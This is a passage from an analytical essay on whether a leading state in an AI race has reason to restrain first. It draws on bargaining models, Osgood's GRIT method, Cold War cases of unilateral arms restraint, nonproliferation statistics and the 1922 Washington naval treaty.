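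The result is sensitive to what states want, and Aarne and Petrie chose a W of 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would put W near 1, while one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. If W is 2, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning refuses unless the risk of catastrophe is at least 37.5 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also admit that losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe, although the model values both at 0. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the leader would refuse if it valued losing at more than 0.25.

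When the leader refuses, the two sides can still find terms that suit both. At a 10 per cent risk, the leader needs an agreement worth at least 1.08, and the follower will accept anything above 0.27. If they can divide the total value of 2 between them, the follower has to give up only 0.08 from an equal split for the leader to agree. It might do this by accepting a lower limit on its own computing capacity. But the leader could hold out for nearly 1.73, because the follower would still prefer the remainder to racing.

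This conflicts with Shue's principles of fairness, which would usually put the larger burden on the leader. In the bargain, the leader can instead demand extra compensation for stopping. An agreement on the leader's terms might be in both sides' interest and still leave the follower with a grievance like the one that states without nuclear weapons have about the NPT. Conversely, the leader can share other discoveries in return for the follower's restraint, as Stafford and Trager suggest in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that uncertainty and unequal capacities prevent robust cooperation on new technologies.

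A leader that expects its advantage to shrink has a reason to settle early. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and the leader's chance of winning falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Racing is then worth only 0.81 to the leader, and the least the follower would accept rises from 0.27 to 0.54. The most the leader could demand therefore falls from 1.73 to 1.46. The follower can make the same calculation and may prefer to delay.

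### From joining to going first

A leader that would join an agreement may still be unwilling to restrain before the follower does. If the leader pauses first, the follower might match the pause or use the time to catch up. By the earlier rule for a first mover, pausing first is in the leader's interest only if the chance that the follower matches is above L/(G + L), where G is the leader's gain if the follower matches and L is the leader's loss if it does not.

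At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader in the example values racing at 0.96 and an agreement at 1, so G, its gain from an agreement, is only 0.04. If an unmatched pause would cut its chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, L, its loss from that pause, is 0.24, and it needs to be 86 per cent sure that the follower will match it. If a shorter pause would cut its chance only to 75 per cent, L is 0.06 and it needs to be 60 per cent sure. With the longer pause and a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, it needs to be 57 per cent sure. At a 10 per cent risk, it would rather race than have the agreement, so it should not go first on equal terms.

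In this example a larger lead makes restraint less attractive, but the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite result. In its model, each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. If both pause, they keep their relative positions, and the leader will probably still win safely. The leader therefore gives up little by pausing, while the follower loses its best chance of overtaking.

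Their formulas show how much a lead matters. In a winner-takes-all contest where the states are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible, two equal states both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When this ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If the leader instead has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, it pauses even against a racing follower once the ratio reaches about 1.4, but the follower keeps racing until it reaches about 3.6.

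Between those two figures, restraint is in the leader's interest even though the follower exploits it. Pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent, because only a win by the follower is then dangerous. A leader far enough ahead may therefore have reason to pause first without expecting the follower to join it.

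However, this result depends on how the model defines "pause". A state that pauses alone can still win the race, so pausing in the model means developing the technology slowly and with perfect safety. A leader that stopped work altogether could not expect a 62 per cent chance of winning.

The two models differ on the effect of a lead because they rest on different assumptions about what an agreement does to it. In the treaty-entry example, the agreement is worth the same to both states, so the leader gives up its advantage by joining. In Roussel and colleagues' model, mutual restraint preserves the advantage. A leader will prefer the second kind of agreement, but a follower may see it as another cut-off date like the one in the NPT.

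### Signals that an untrustworthy state would not send

The leader usually doesn't know whether the follower wants mutual restraint or would rather win alone, and the follower has the same doubt about the leader. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can show it is trustworthy with a costly signal, a concession that a state planning to exploit the other side would be unwilling to make. A small gesture proves little because a dishonest state would make it too, but a very large one may be too dangerous even for an honest state that is unsure of its rival.

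The kind of sacrifice matters as well as its size. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a state that tricks its rival into restraint gains 3, since its payoff rises from 1 to 4. In the trust dilemma table, a state that achieves mutual restraint gains only 2. A gesture that lowered every state's payoff by 2.5 would therefore deter the honest state but not the cheat. A convincing signal has to hurt the cheat more than the honest state, for example by removing something the cheat would need to race. Dismantling a data centre that is useful mainly for training the most advanced models would do this better than paying for a conference on AI safety.

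A state with a large lead can show restraint at little risk, but this makes the signal less convincing. If the leader could give up six months of progress and remain ahead, the follower may conclude that it has sacrificed nothing important. To be convincing, the leader would have to give up enough that it would be hurt if the follower exploited its restraint. It can limit that risk by moving in small steps, as in graduated tension reduction.

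### When inspection exposes secrets

Inspection is an alternative to trust, but it can fail even when both sides want an agreement. As Katzke and Futerman recount the argument in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, states may prefer an expensive arms race to an agreement.

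In 1946 it was mainly the follower, the Soviet Union, that worried about what inspectors might learn, but in an AI race the leader may have more to hide. An inspector who learned how the leader trained its best models could help the follower catch up. A leader that opened its laboratories first would therefore risk giving away knowledge it could not take back.

Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence. They draw on Vaynman and Volpe, who found that arms control is easier when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not deeply integrated into a state's economy and armed forces. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside. A state could also keep its training computers and its military computers at separate sites, so that inspectors at one learned nothing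 about the other.

That seems too optimistic about telling projects apart. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the computers inside are training an ordinary commercial model or a much more dangerous one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a small secure processor on each AI chip to report how the chip's owner had used it, or to block uses that the agreement prohibited. Inspectors might then confirm compliance without reading the leader's research. States would still have to trust the processor, which might contain a hidden flaw that its designer could exploit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together, or each supply a processor that checks the other's output.

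The two versions of the scheme carry different risks. Chips that only report violations leave each state with a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement broke down. Chips that block violations prevent this as long as they work, but a state that found a way around them would have a bigger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

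### Does a narrower gap make the race more dangerous?

If only the leader pauses, its lead shrinks. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates for competing firms, suggests why a smaller lead could be dangerous. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows progress, so the competitor with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. A number e, also between 0 and 1, measures enmity. When e is 1, a competitor considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

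Suppose the competitors know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by g and chooses safety s. The leader's safest choice follows in three steps:

1. To overtake the leader, the follower must set its own safety just below s − g, which would also be roughly its payoff.
2. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s.
3. It therefore holds back as long as s − g ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ g/e.

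The safest level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore g/e, capped at 1. If e is 0.8 and the lead, g, is 0.4, the safety level is 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the competitors are nearly tied.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that narrowing the gap between leader and follower can either increase or reduce danger. In their model, states learn over time how to use a technology more safely and have to decide whether to deploy it before they understand the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so narrowing the gap adds danger. If the rivals are very hostile and the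 follower is fairly close, the follower will gamble on a technology it does not yet understand, because it has little other chance of winning. Narrowing the gap then reduces danger, because a follower that has caught up can compete without taking so large a risk.

In these models, a leader therefore has no general reason to protect its lead for the sake of safety. The effect of a pause depends partly on whether it makes rivals less hostile. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a pause that halves the lead cuts the leader's safest level by up to half if enmity stays the same, but leaves that level unchanged if enmity also halves.

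## What happened when states restrained first?

A state that restrains first may want a rival with the same capability to cut back too, or it may want states without the capability to remain without it. Rivals usually respond in public, since governments announce when they halt a programme. A state without the capability responds as hoped by remaining without it, which it might have done anyway. Historians can therefore study rivals case by case, while researchers who study states without the capability rely more on statistics.

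### Osgood's method for reversing an arms race

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the best-known method for restraining first when facing an armed rival. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a group at Harvard that the great powers already responded to each other's every military move, and that this habit offered some hope of reducing the danger. *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes a similar argument that the arms race grew out of a long series of unilateral steps rather than an international agreement, so unilateral steps might also reverse it.

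Osgood's 1962 book called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) prints his six rules. Together with his condition that a state must never give up its deterrent, they work roughly like this:

1. The state keeps enough nuclear forces throughout to deter an attack.
2. It chooses a small concession that the rival does not expect, announces it before acting, and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
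3. It invites the rival to reciprocate in some form, which need not be the same one.
4. If the rival responds, the next concession can carry more risk. If not, the state continues with low-risk steps for a considerable time.

Osgood wanted to end a deadlock in which each side waited for the other to concede. His steps could be cultural, scientific or economic as well as military. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small and reversible enough to keep the first mover safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

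It is hard to do both, because a step that a state can easily reverse makes a poor costly signal. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood cites a related objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler. A rival that keeps its word on small matters may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and GRIT contains nothing to prevent that. Osgood seems to have taken this danger more seriously over time. According to Bidgood, the ten criteria he listed in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover from a rival that defects.

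The table lists four occasions on which a superpower restrained first.

| First mover | What it gave up | Rival's response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, June 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Small gestures, then a treaty | Five days for the first gesture, eight weeks for the treaty |
| Nixon, November 1969 | All biological weapons | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | 29 months |
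| Gorbachev, August 1985 | All nuclear tests | The United States kept testing | No matching halt in nearly 19 months |
| Bush, September 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Similar withdrawals | Eight days |

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet Premier Khrushchev responded five days later by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a "hotline" for emergencies. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Bunn writes for the Belfer Center that the two sides also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops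 in Central Europe and the production of bomb material.

The United States gave up little by taking the first step. It had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could continue testing underground. It had also learned from an earlier halt. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in March 1958, and the United States and Britain had followed that autumn. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States answered with underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. To win support for the 1963 treaty, Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories ready to restart at short notice, which meant the country would lose less if Moscow cheated again.

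Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear testing is the most promising case for Osgood's method, but the Soviet response may have had other causes. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Soviet Union had not tested in the atmosphere since December, so, like the United States, it gave up little by halting. The two countries had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate whatever Kennedy said.

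Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. Bunn says that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by someone in Ann Arbor, Michigan, though he may never have opened it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the episode shows how the Soviet Union answered one well-timed concession, but it is much weaker evidence about Osgood's planned sequence of growing concessions.

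The exchange slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it in "The Kennedy Experiment", thought American officials feared public hopes were rising too high. West Germany was objecting and an election was approaching. Etzioni also noticed a risk that critics of unilateral steps had not foreseen. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. A state that goes first can therefore lose control of the pace even when its rival cooperates. Bunn thinks Etzioni ended his account too early and missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

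The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, though all the later tests were underground. The Soviet Union, the main rival, reciprocated, and most other countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. China, the follower closest to a bomb, exploded its first one in the atmosphere in October 1964.

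### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He went much further than Osgood recommended by giving up a whole class of weapon at once, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

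The United States still gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought that these weapons were unreliable and too slow to decide a battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. They also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had a reason to stop even if no other country did.

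The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped that condition in March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it has no inspectors.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,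 a senior Soviet scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Nixon's decision did not cause the Soviet programme, which went back to the 1920s, and the United States would probably not have stopped it by keeping weapons that its own generals hardly wanted. But anyone who had judged the policy in 1972 by the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention would have called it a success. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were also hiding a programme. If that view was common, inspection would have both exposed the Soviet programme and shown Moscow that the American one had ended. This supports Baruch's point that a promise without inspection cannot protect the states that keep it.

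States that did not already have the weapons have a better record. Nearly 190 states have joined the convention, and most have never shown signs of wanting the weapons. The exceptions include Iraq and South Africa, which ran secret programmes in the 1980s. The American example may have helped, but the military drawbacks that made the weapons easy for Nixon to give up could also explain this record.

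### Gorbachev's unanswered test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same and extended the halt several times. In some ways he followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had, since he announced the step in advance, asked for a reply and kept up the halt for a long time without one. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

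Soviet weapons designers went without test results for the year and a half of the halt, while their American counterparts kept collecting theirs. The halt did not weaken the existing Soviet arsenal, and Gorbachev could end it at any time. He risked more than Kennedy had in 1963, but far too little to endanger Soviet security.

The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable, that the Soviet Union had finished a round of tests just before stopping, and that Washington could not be sure of detecting small secret explosions. It also wanted tests for its missile defence research. The main reason seems to be that American officials preferred to go on testing even if the Soviet Union never tested again. When a state prefers to continue whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains nothing by stopping first.

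Gorbachev had more success outside the Reagan administration. In 1986 he let a private American environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could monitor a test ban. That August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests. It dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

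Gorbachev announced a second halt to nuclear testing in October 1991. This time Congress imposed a US halt within a year, and President Clinton later extended it. The two Soviet halts were much alike, but by 1991 the Cold War was nearly over and the United States had less use for new warhead designs. This is some evidence that a rival's circumstances matter more than how carefully the first mover designs its gesture.

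### The paired withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines and take its long-range bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but did not wait for it to agree. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced very similar withdrawals and a second halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Bidgood counts both Bush and Kennedy as presidents who used Osgood's approach.

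Again, the first mover gave up weapons it no longer needed much. Germany had reunited and the Soviet-led alliance had dissolved, so American short-range missiles in Germany could mostly hit Germany itself or countries that had stopped being enemies. The United States kept its long-range forces and several hundred bombs for aircraft in Europe.

Bush also had an urgent reason to act. After Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials feared that Moscow would lose control of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet republics. Gorbachev had the same reason to collect them, so both governments wanted a similar outcome and mainly needed to avoid years of bargaining. The treaty they had signed that July to cut long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992, Russia said it had brought home all the short-range weapons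 from the other republics.

The two governments moved quickly partly because they did not provide for inspections. Neither had the right to count the other's short-range warheads, and neither can count them today. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to complete its withdrawals. Independent analysts estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of these warheads, compared with about 200 American ones.

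Bush's decision also drew a response from North Korea, which did not yet have nuclear weapons. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991. Within weeks the two Koreas agreed not to have nuclear weapons or plants for making bomb material, and in January 1992 North Korea signed an inspection agreement that it had put off for years. Inspectors then found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended that decision three months later. North Korea later built a bomb, so its cooperation in early 1992 did not prove that restraint by a holder persuades others to abstain.

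### States that gave up their weapons altogether

Superpowers that restrained first still kept thousands of nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only country that has built its own bombs and then dismantled all of them. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling in 1990, when the country had six finished bombs, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme only in March 1993, after the bombs were gone.

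South Africa had no nuclear rival whose response it needed. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. Zambia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe joined the NPT in the same year, but they did not yet know officially that their neighbour had had a bomb. South Africa's choice shows that a state can give up all its nuclear weapons and let inspectors confirm it afterwards, but it is not evidence of how an armed enemy would respond. It also did not start a trend. Scheinman (2021) points out that North Korea later took South Africa's place, so the number of nuclear-armed states was the same as thirty years before.

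Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory despite having a nuclear-armed neighbour. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had together. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, relief from some of its energy debts and American money for dismantling missiles. On 5 December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, and the last warheads left in 1996.

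Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Under the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, the signatories had to consult if another country attacked Ukraine with conventional weapons, but none had to defend it. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to accept the deal, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it because he did not think Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons.

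Whether Ukraine had a usable arsenal to keep is a matter of dispute. Those who doubt it make these points:

- Moscow held the launch codes and commanded the forces that controlled the warheads, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles in 1991.
- Ukraine had no plants for making or servicing warheads, which deteriorate with age.
- Its missiles were built to fly between continents, and many were poorly suited to targets in nearby Russia.
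- Russia and the West would both have punished an attempt to take control, and Russia might have attacked to prevent it.

Those who think Ukraine gave up something real reply that it had physical custody of the bases from 1992 and could probably have blocked a launch. It also had skilled engineers and one of the world's largest missile factories. Proponents of this view think Ukrainian specialists could have bypassed the codes, replaced parts of the control system or reused the nuclear material within a year or two. The bombers and their cruise missiles might have been easier to convert than the long-range missiles. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because its army could not hold off Russia and no Western country would protect it.

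The doubters are right that Ukraine was not a working nuclear power in 1994, so its later invasion does not show what happens when a country gives up a working deterrent. Ukraine gave up a chance to build one, which would have been expensive and dangerous. That chance still had value, or Russia and the United States would not have worked so hard to get Ukraine to give it up. We can't know whether Ukraine would have survived the attempt, or whether Russia would have stayed out in 2014 and 2022. The terms of the deal offer a clearer lesson. Ukraine handed over its warheads within about two years in return for a promise that had to last indefinitely, and it had no way to get them back when Russia broke the promise twenty years later.

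Durable promises nevertheless seem most likely to persuade states to stop. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compares how outside powers dealt with states seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Cooperative offers with a lasting peacetime commitment, such as an alliance, were the most likely to make a state give up its programme and carried little risk of making matters worse. Coercion sometimes worked but often encouraged the state to go further. The data end before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so they cannot show whether states have since become less willing to accept such commitments. Libya's experience is a further warning to governments considering such an offer. Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003, Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader in 2011, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

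### Do non-holders abstain because holders disarm?

States without nuclear weapons often say they would do more for nonproliferation if the nuclear-weapon states did more to disarm. For a long time, hardly anyone tested this claim. Gartzke and Kroenig observed in the introduction to a journal issue on nuclear posture that scholars had written a great deal about why countries want the bomb but, with few exceptions, had not examined how other states' policies encourage or slow its spread.

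*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) reviews the arguments for and against what Knopf calls the linkage hypothesis, the idea that the conduct of nuclear-armed states affects proliferation. Their conduct might directly cause another state to seek weapons, or it might make other states less willing to help enforce the rules, so that a state that wants weapons meets fewer obstacles. Most critics say neither effect exists, because governments respond to their regional enemies. Some expect the opposite effect, with American allies building their own weapons if the United States disarmed.

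Knopf examined explanations based on security, institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and found that no argument for or against a link between disarmament and nonproliferation applies everywhere. Regional enemies matter, for example, but a regional enemy may itself be a recognised nuclear-weapon state, as China is for India. He infers that some link probably exists and that its strength varies. He thinks the strongest reason for it is the resentment of unfair treatment that Tannenwald and Müller describe. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a Belfer Center summary of the work, he expects a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a positive but modest effect.

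He is less worried about the allies. A research project he led found that countries under American protection judge that protection mainly by their relations with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and whether they are consulted. They pay little attention to the number of American warheads.

Knopf's review assesses arguments and does not measure how often the link appears. The inference from "no explanation always holds" to "some link probably exists" is also rather hasty, because the effect could be real in a few cases but too small to influence policy.

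Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, statistically tested a version of the hypothesis. He compared the size of the American arsenal in each year from 1945 to 2011 with other countries' behavior, including whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave sensitive nuclear help to states without nuclear weapons, and how states voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to any of these outcomes. The result held when he used other measures of the arsenal and when he analyzed subsets of the data. He concludes that other security, economic and political factors explain nearly all of the variation.

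This is good evidence against the simple claim that fewer American warheads mean less proliferation. It is weaker evidence about disarmament, for three reasons.

The American nuclear arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and still had nearly 5,000 in 2011. It was very small only in its first years, when the United States was building up and no nonproliferation treaty existed. No state with a large arsenal has cut it to near zero, so there is no data on how states without nuclear weapons would respond if one did.

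The size of the arsenal is also the same for every country in a given year. Even a study of well over a hundred countries therefore has only 67 yearly values of arsenal size, and these rise and fall with the Cold War. This makes the effect of fewer warheads hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1989.

Successful proliferation is also rare, so researchers could easily miss a large effect of disarmament on it. Nine countries followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2011, which is about one every seven years, or three every twenty. If disarmament halved that rate, one or two countries would be expected to acquire them in twenty years. But even at the old rate, about 20 per cent of twenty-year periods would have at most one new nuclear state by chance. The problem is smaller when studying whether countries explore or pursue nuclear weapons, because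 more countries have done so.

Knopf would add that warhead numbers are the wrong measure. He argues that non-holders care more about whether a holder intends to keep nuclear weapons for good, and that American ratification of the test ban would impress them more than another cut. This is reasonable and fits what non-holders asked for at the NPT conferences. But the same argument can be used to explain away every failure to win cooperation by saying the holders were not sincere enough, and then no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

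The early Obama years offer a partial test, because the United States changed its declared intentions as well as its weapons numbers. In April 2009 President Obama committed the country to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and a year later he signed New START. In May 2010 the NPT review conference agreed on an action plan, after the 2005 conference had failed to reach agreement. In June, however, Brazil and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (Ford 2010) said that it must have been "a disheartening year" for people who thought that greater credibility on disarmament would unite the world against proliferation.

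Ford is right that the most ambitious hopes failed. But one year is too short to test whether trust that eroded over decades can be rebuilt, and the sanctions undercut a fuel deal that Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated with Iran. The Obama policy seems to have led to a more cooperative conference but not much help with a difficult case.

That division also appears in the 2009 report of a bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy, which Reif (2013) quotes. The commission doubted that unilateral American cuts would have any positive effect on North Korea or Iran. But it thought other countries might show less restraint, or support nonproliferation less, if the holders took no further agreed steps to rely less on nuclear weapons. Reif adds that non-holders would hardly have made the NPT permanent in 1995 if the holders had denied any obligation to disarm. If so, a promise of disarmament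 has influenced non-holders at least once, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to disarmament itself.

### Does the NPT hold non-holders back?

The nuclear-armed states' failure to keep their promises under the treaty matters more if other states abstained mainly because it persuaded or constrained them than if most of them never wanted the bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the optimists' case, which is that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating less worthwhile, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

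Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because states choose whether to join. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons joins readily and never builds them, which makes the treaty look effective even though it changed nothing. Another country may want the weapons, join under pressure from its allies and then find that inspectors hinder it. A third may join under one government and regret it under the next. All three look the same in the data because each has reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb.

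Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in their own 2016 study. Their method had three main steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, using what researchers can observe about it.
2. They paired cases that looked alike on this estimate and other measures, where one country had joined and the other had not.
3. They compared how often the members and the non-members in these matched cases pursued nuclear weapons.

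In a given year, a country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

The matching can only account for differences researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb tries to hide the signs. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question with this kind of data. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Smaller ones could still mean that the treaty's effect is weaker than the nearly sixfold gap suggests.

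Even if the study estimated the NPT's effect perfectly, it could not show whether non-holders would have abstained just as much without Article VI, the disarmament promise. Members accepted the whole treaty at once, and there is no version without that article to compare it with.

Kaplow (2014) argues that a state relying on others to reciprocate is less likely to obey an agreement when they have a record of breaking it. He finds strong support for this in data on violations of the nonproliferation rules. His later book, *Signing Away the Bomb*, uses membership data and archival studies of Australia and Switzerland to examine why states joined the nonproliferation regime. He finds that governments were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons without some assurance that others would comply, and that signs of an effective treaty reassured them. Stricter rules could therefore attract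 members, although many scholars had expected them to put states off.

Kaplow's evidence is mostly about whether members keep the nonproliferation rules, so it does not measure what disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states would add. But it helps explain why states without nuclear weapons have complained about the nuclear-weapon states for fifty years and still not built their own, since their neighbours' compliance may matter more to them than what the nuclear-weapon states do.

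## How have treaties written unequal duties and timetables?

A state that restrains first can't be sure that others will respond. A treaty can reduce that uncertainty by stating in advance what each side owes and when. Governments have written such treaties in several different ways since 1922. The treaties can be compared on whether and when the inequality ends, whether states that give up an option get anything in return, and whether the other parties can see a breach. The NPT offers states without nuclear weapons civilian nuclear technology and subjects them to inspections, but it sets no end date for the inequality.

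### Fixed ratios at sea

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that each country should scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

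| | Battleships and battlecruisers, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France, Italy (each) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies had a ratio of 5:5:3. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make surplus ships unusable and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, the parties could not start a new battleship for ten years. They had to tell each other the size and dates of replacement ships but had no right to inspect those ships.

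At the Washington Conference, the United States gave up the most warship tonnage, 771,000 tons against 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Much of the American total was unfinished ships. Britain had the largest fleet afloat but accepted parity with the United States because it expected to come third if the race went on, as 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains. A leader that expects its advantage to shrink should settle early, as Britain did.

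Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy's estimate was similar, so it held out for 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, so Hughes's team knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. In return for accepting 60, Japan obtained Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have fewer places to refuel and repair.

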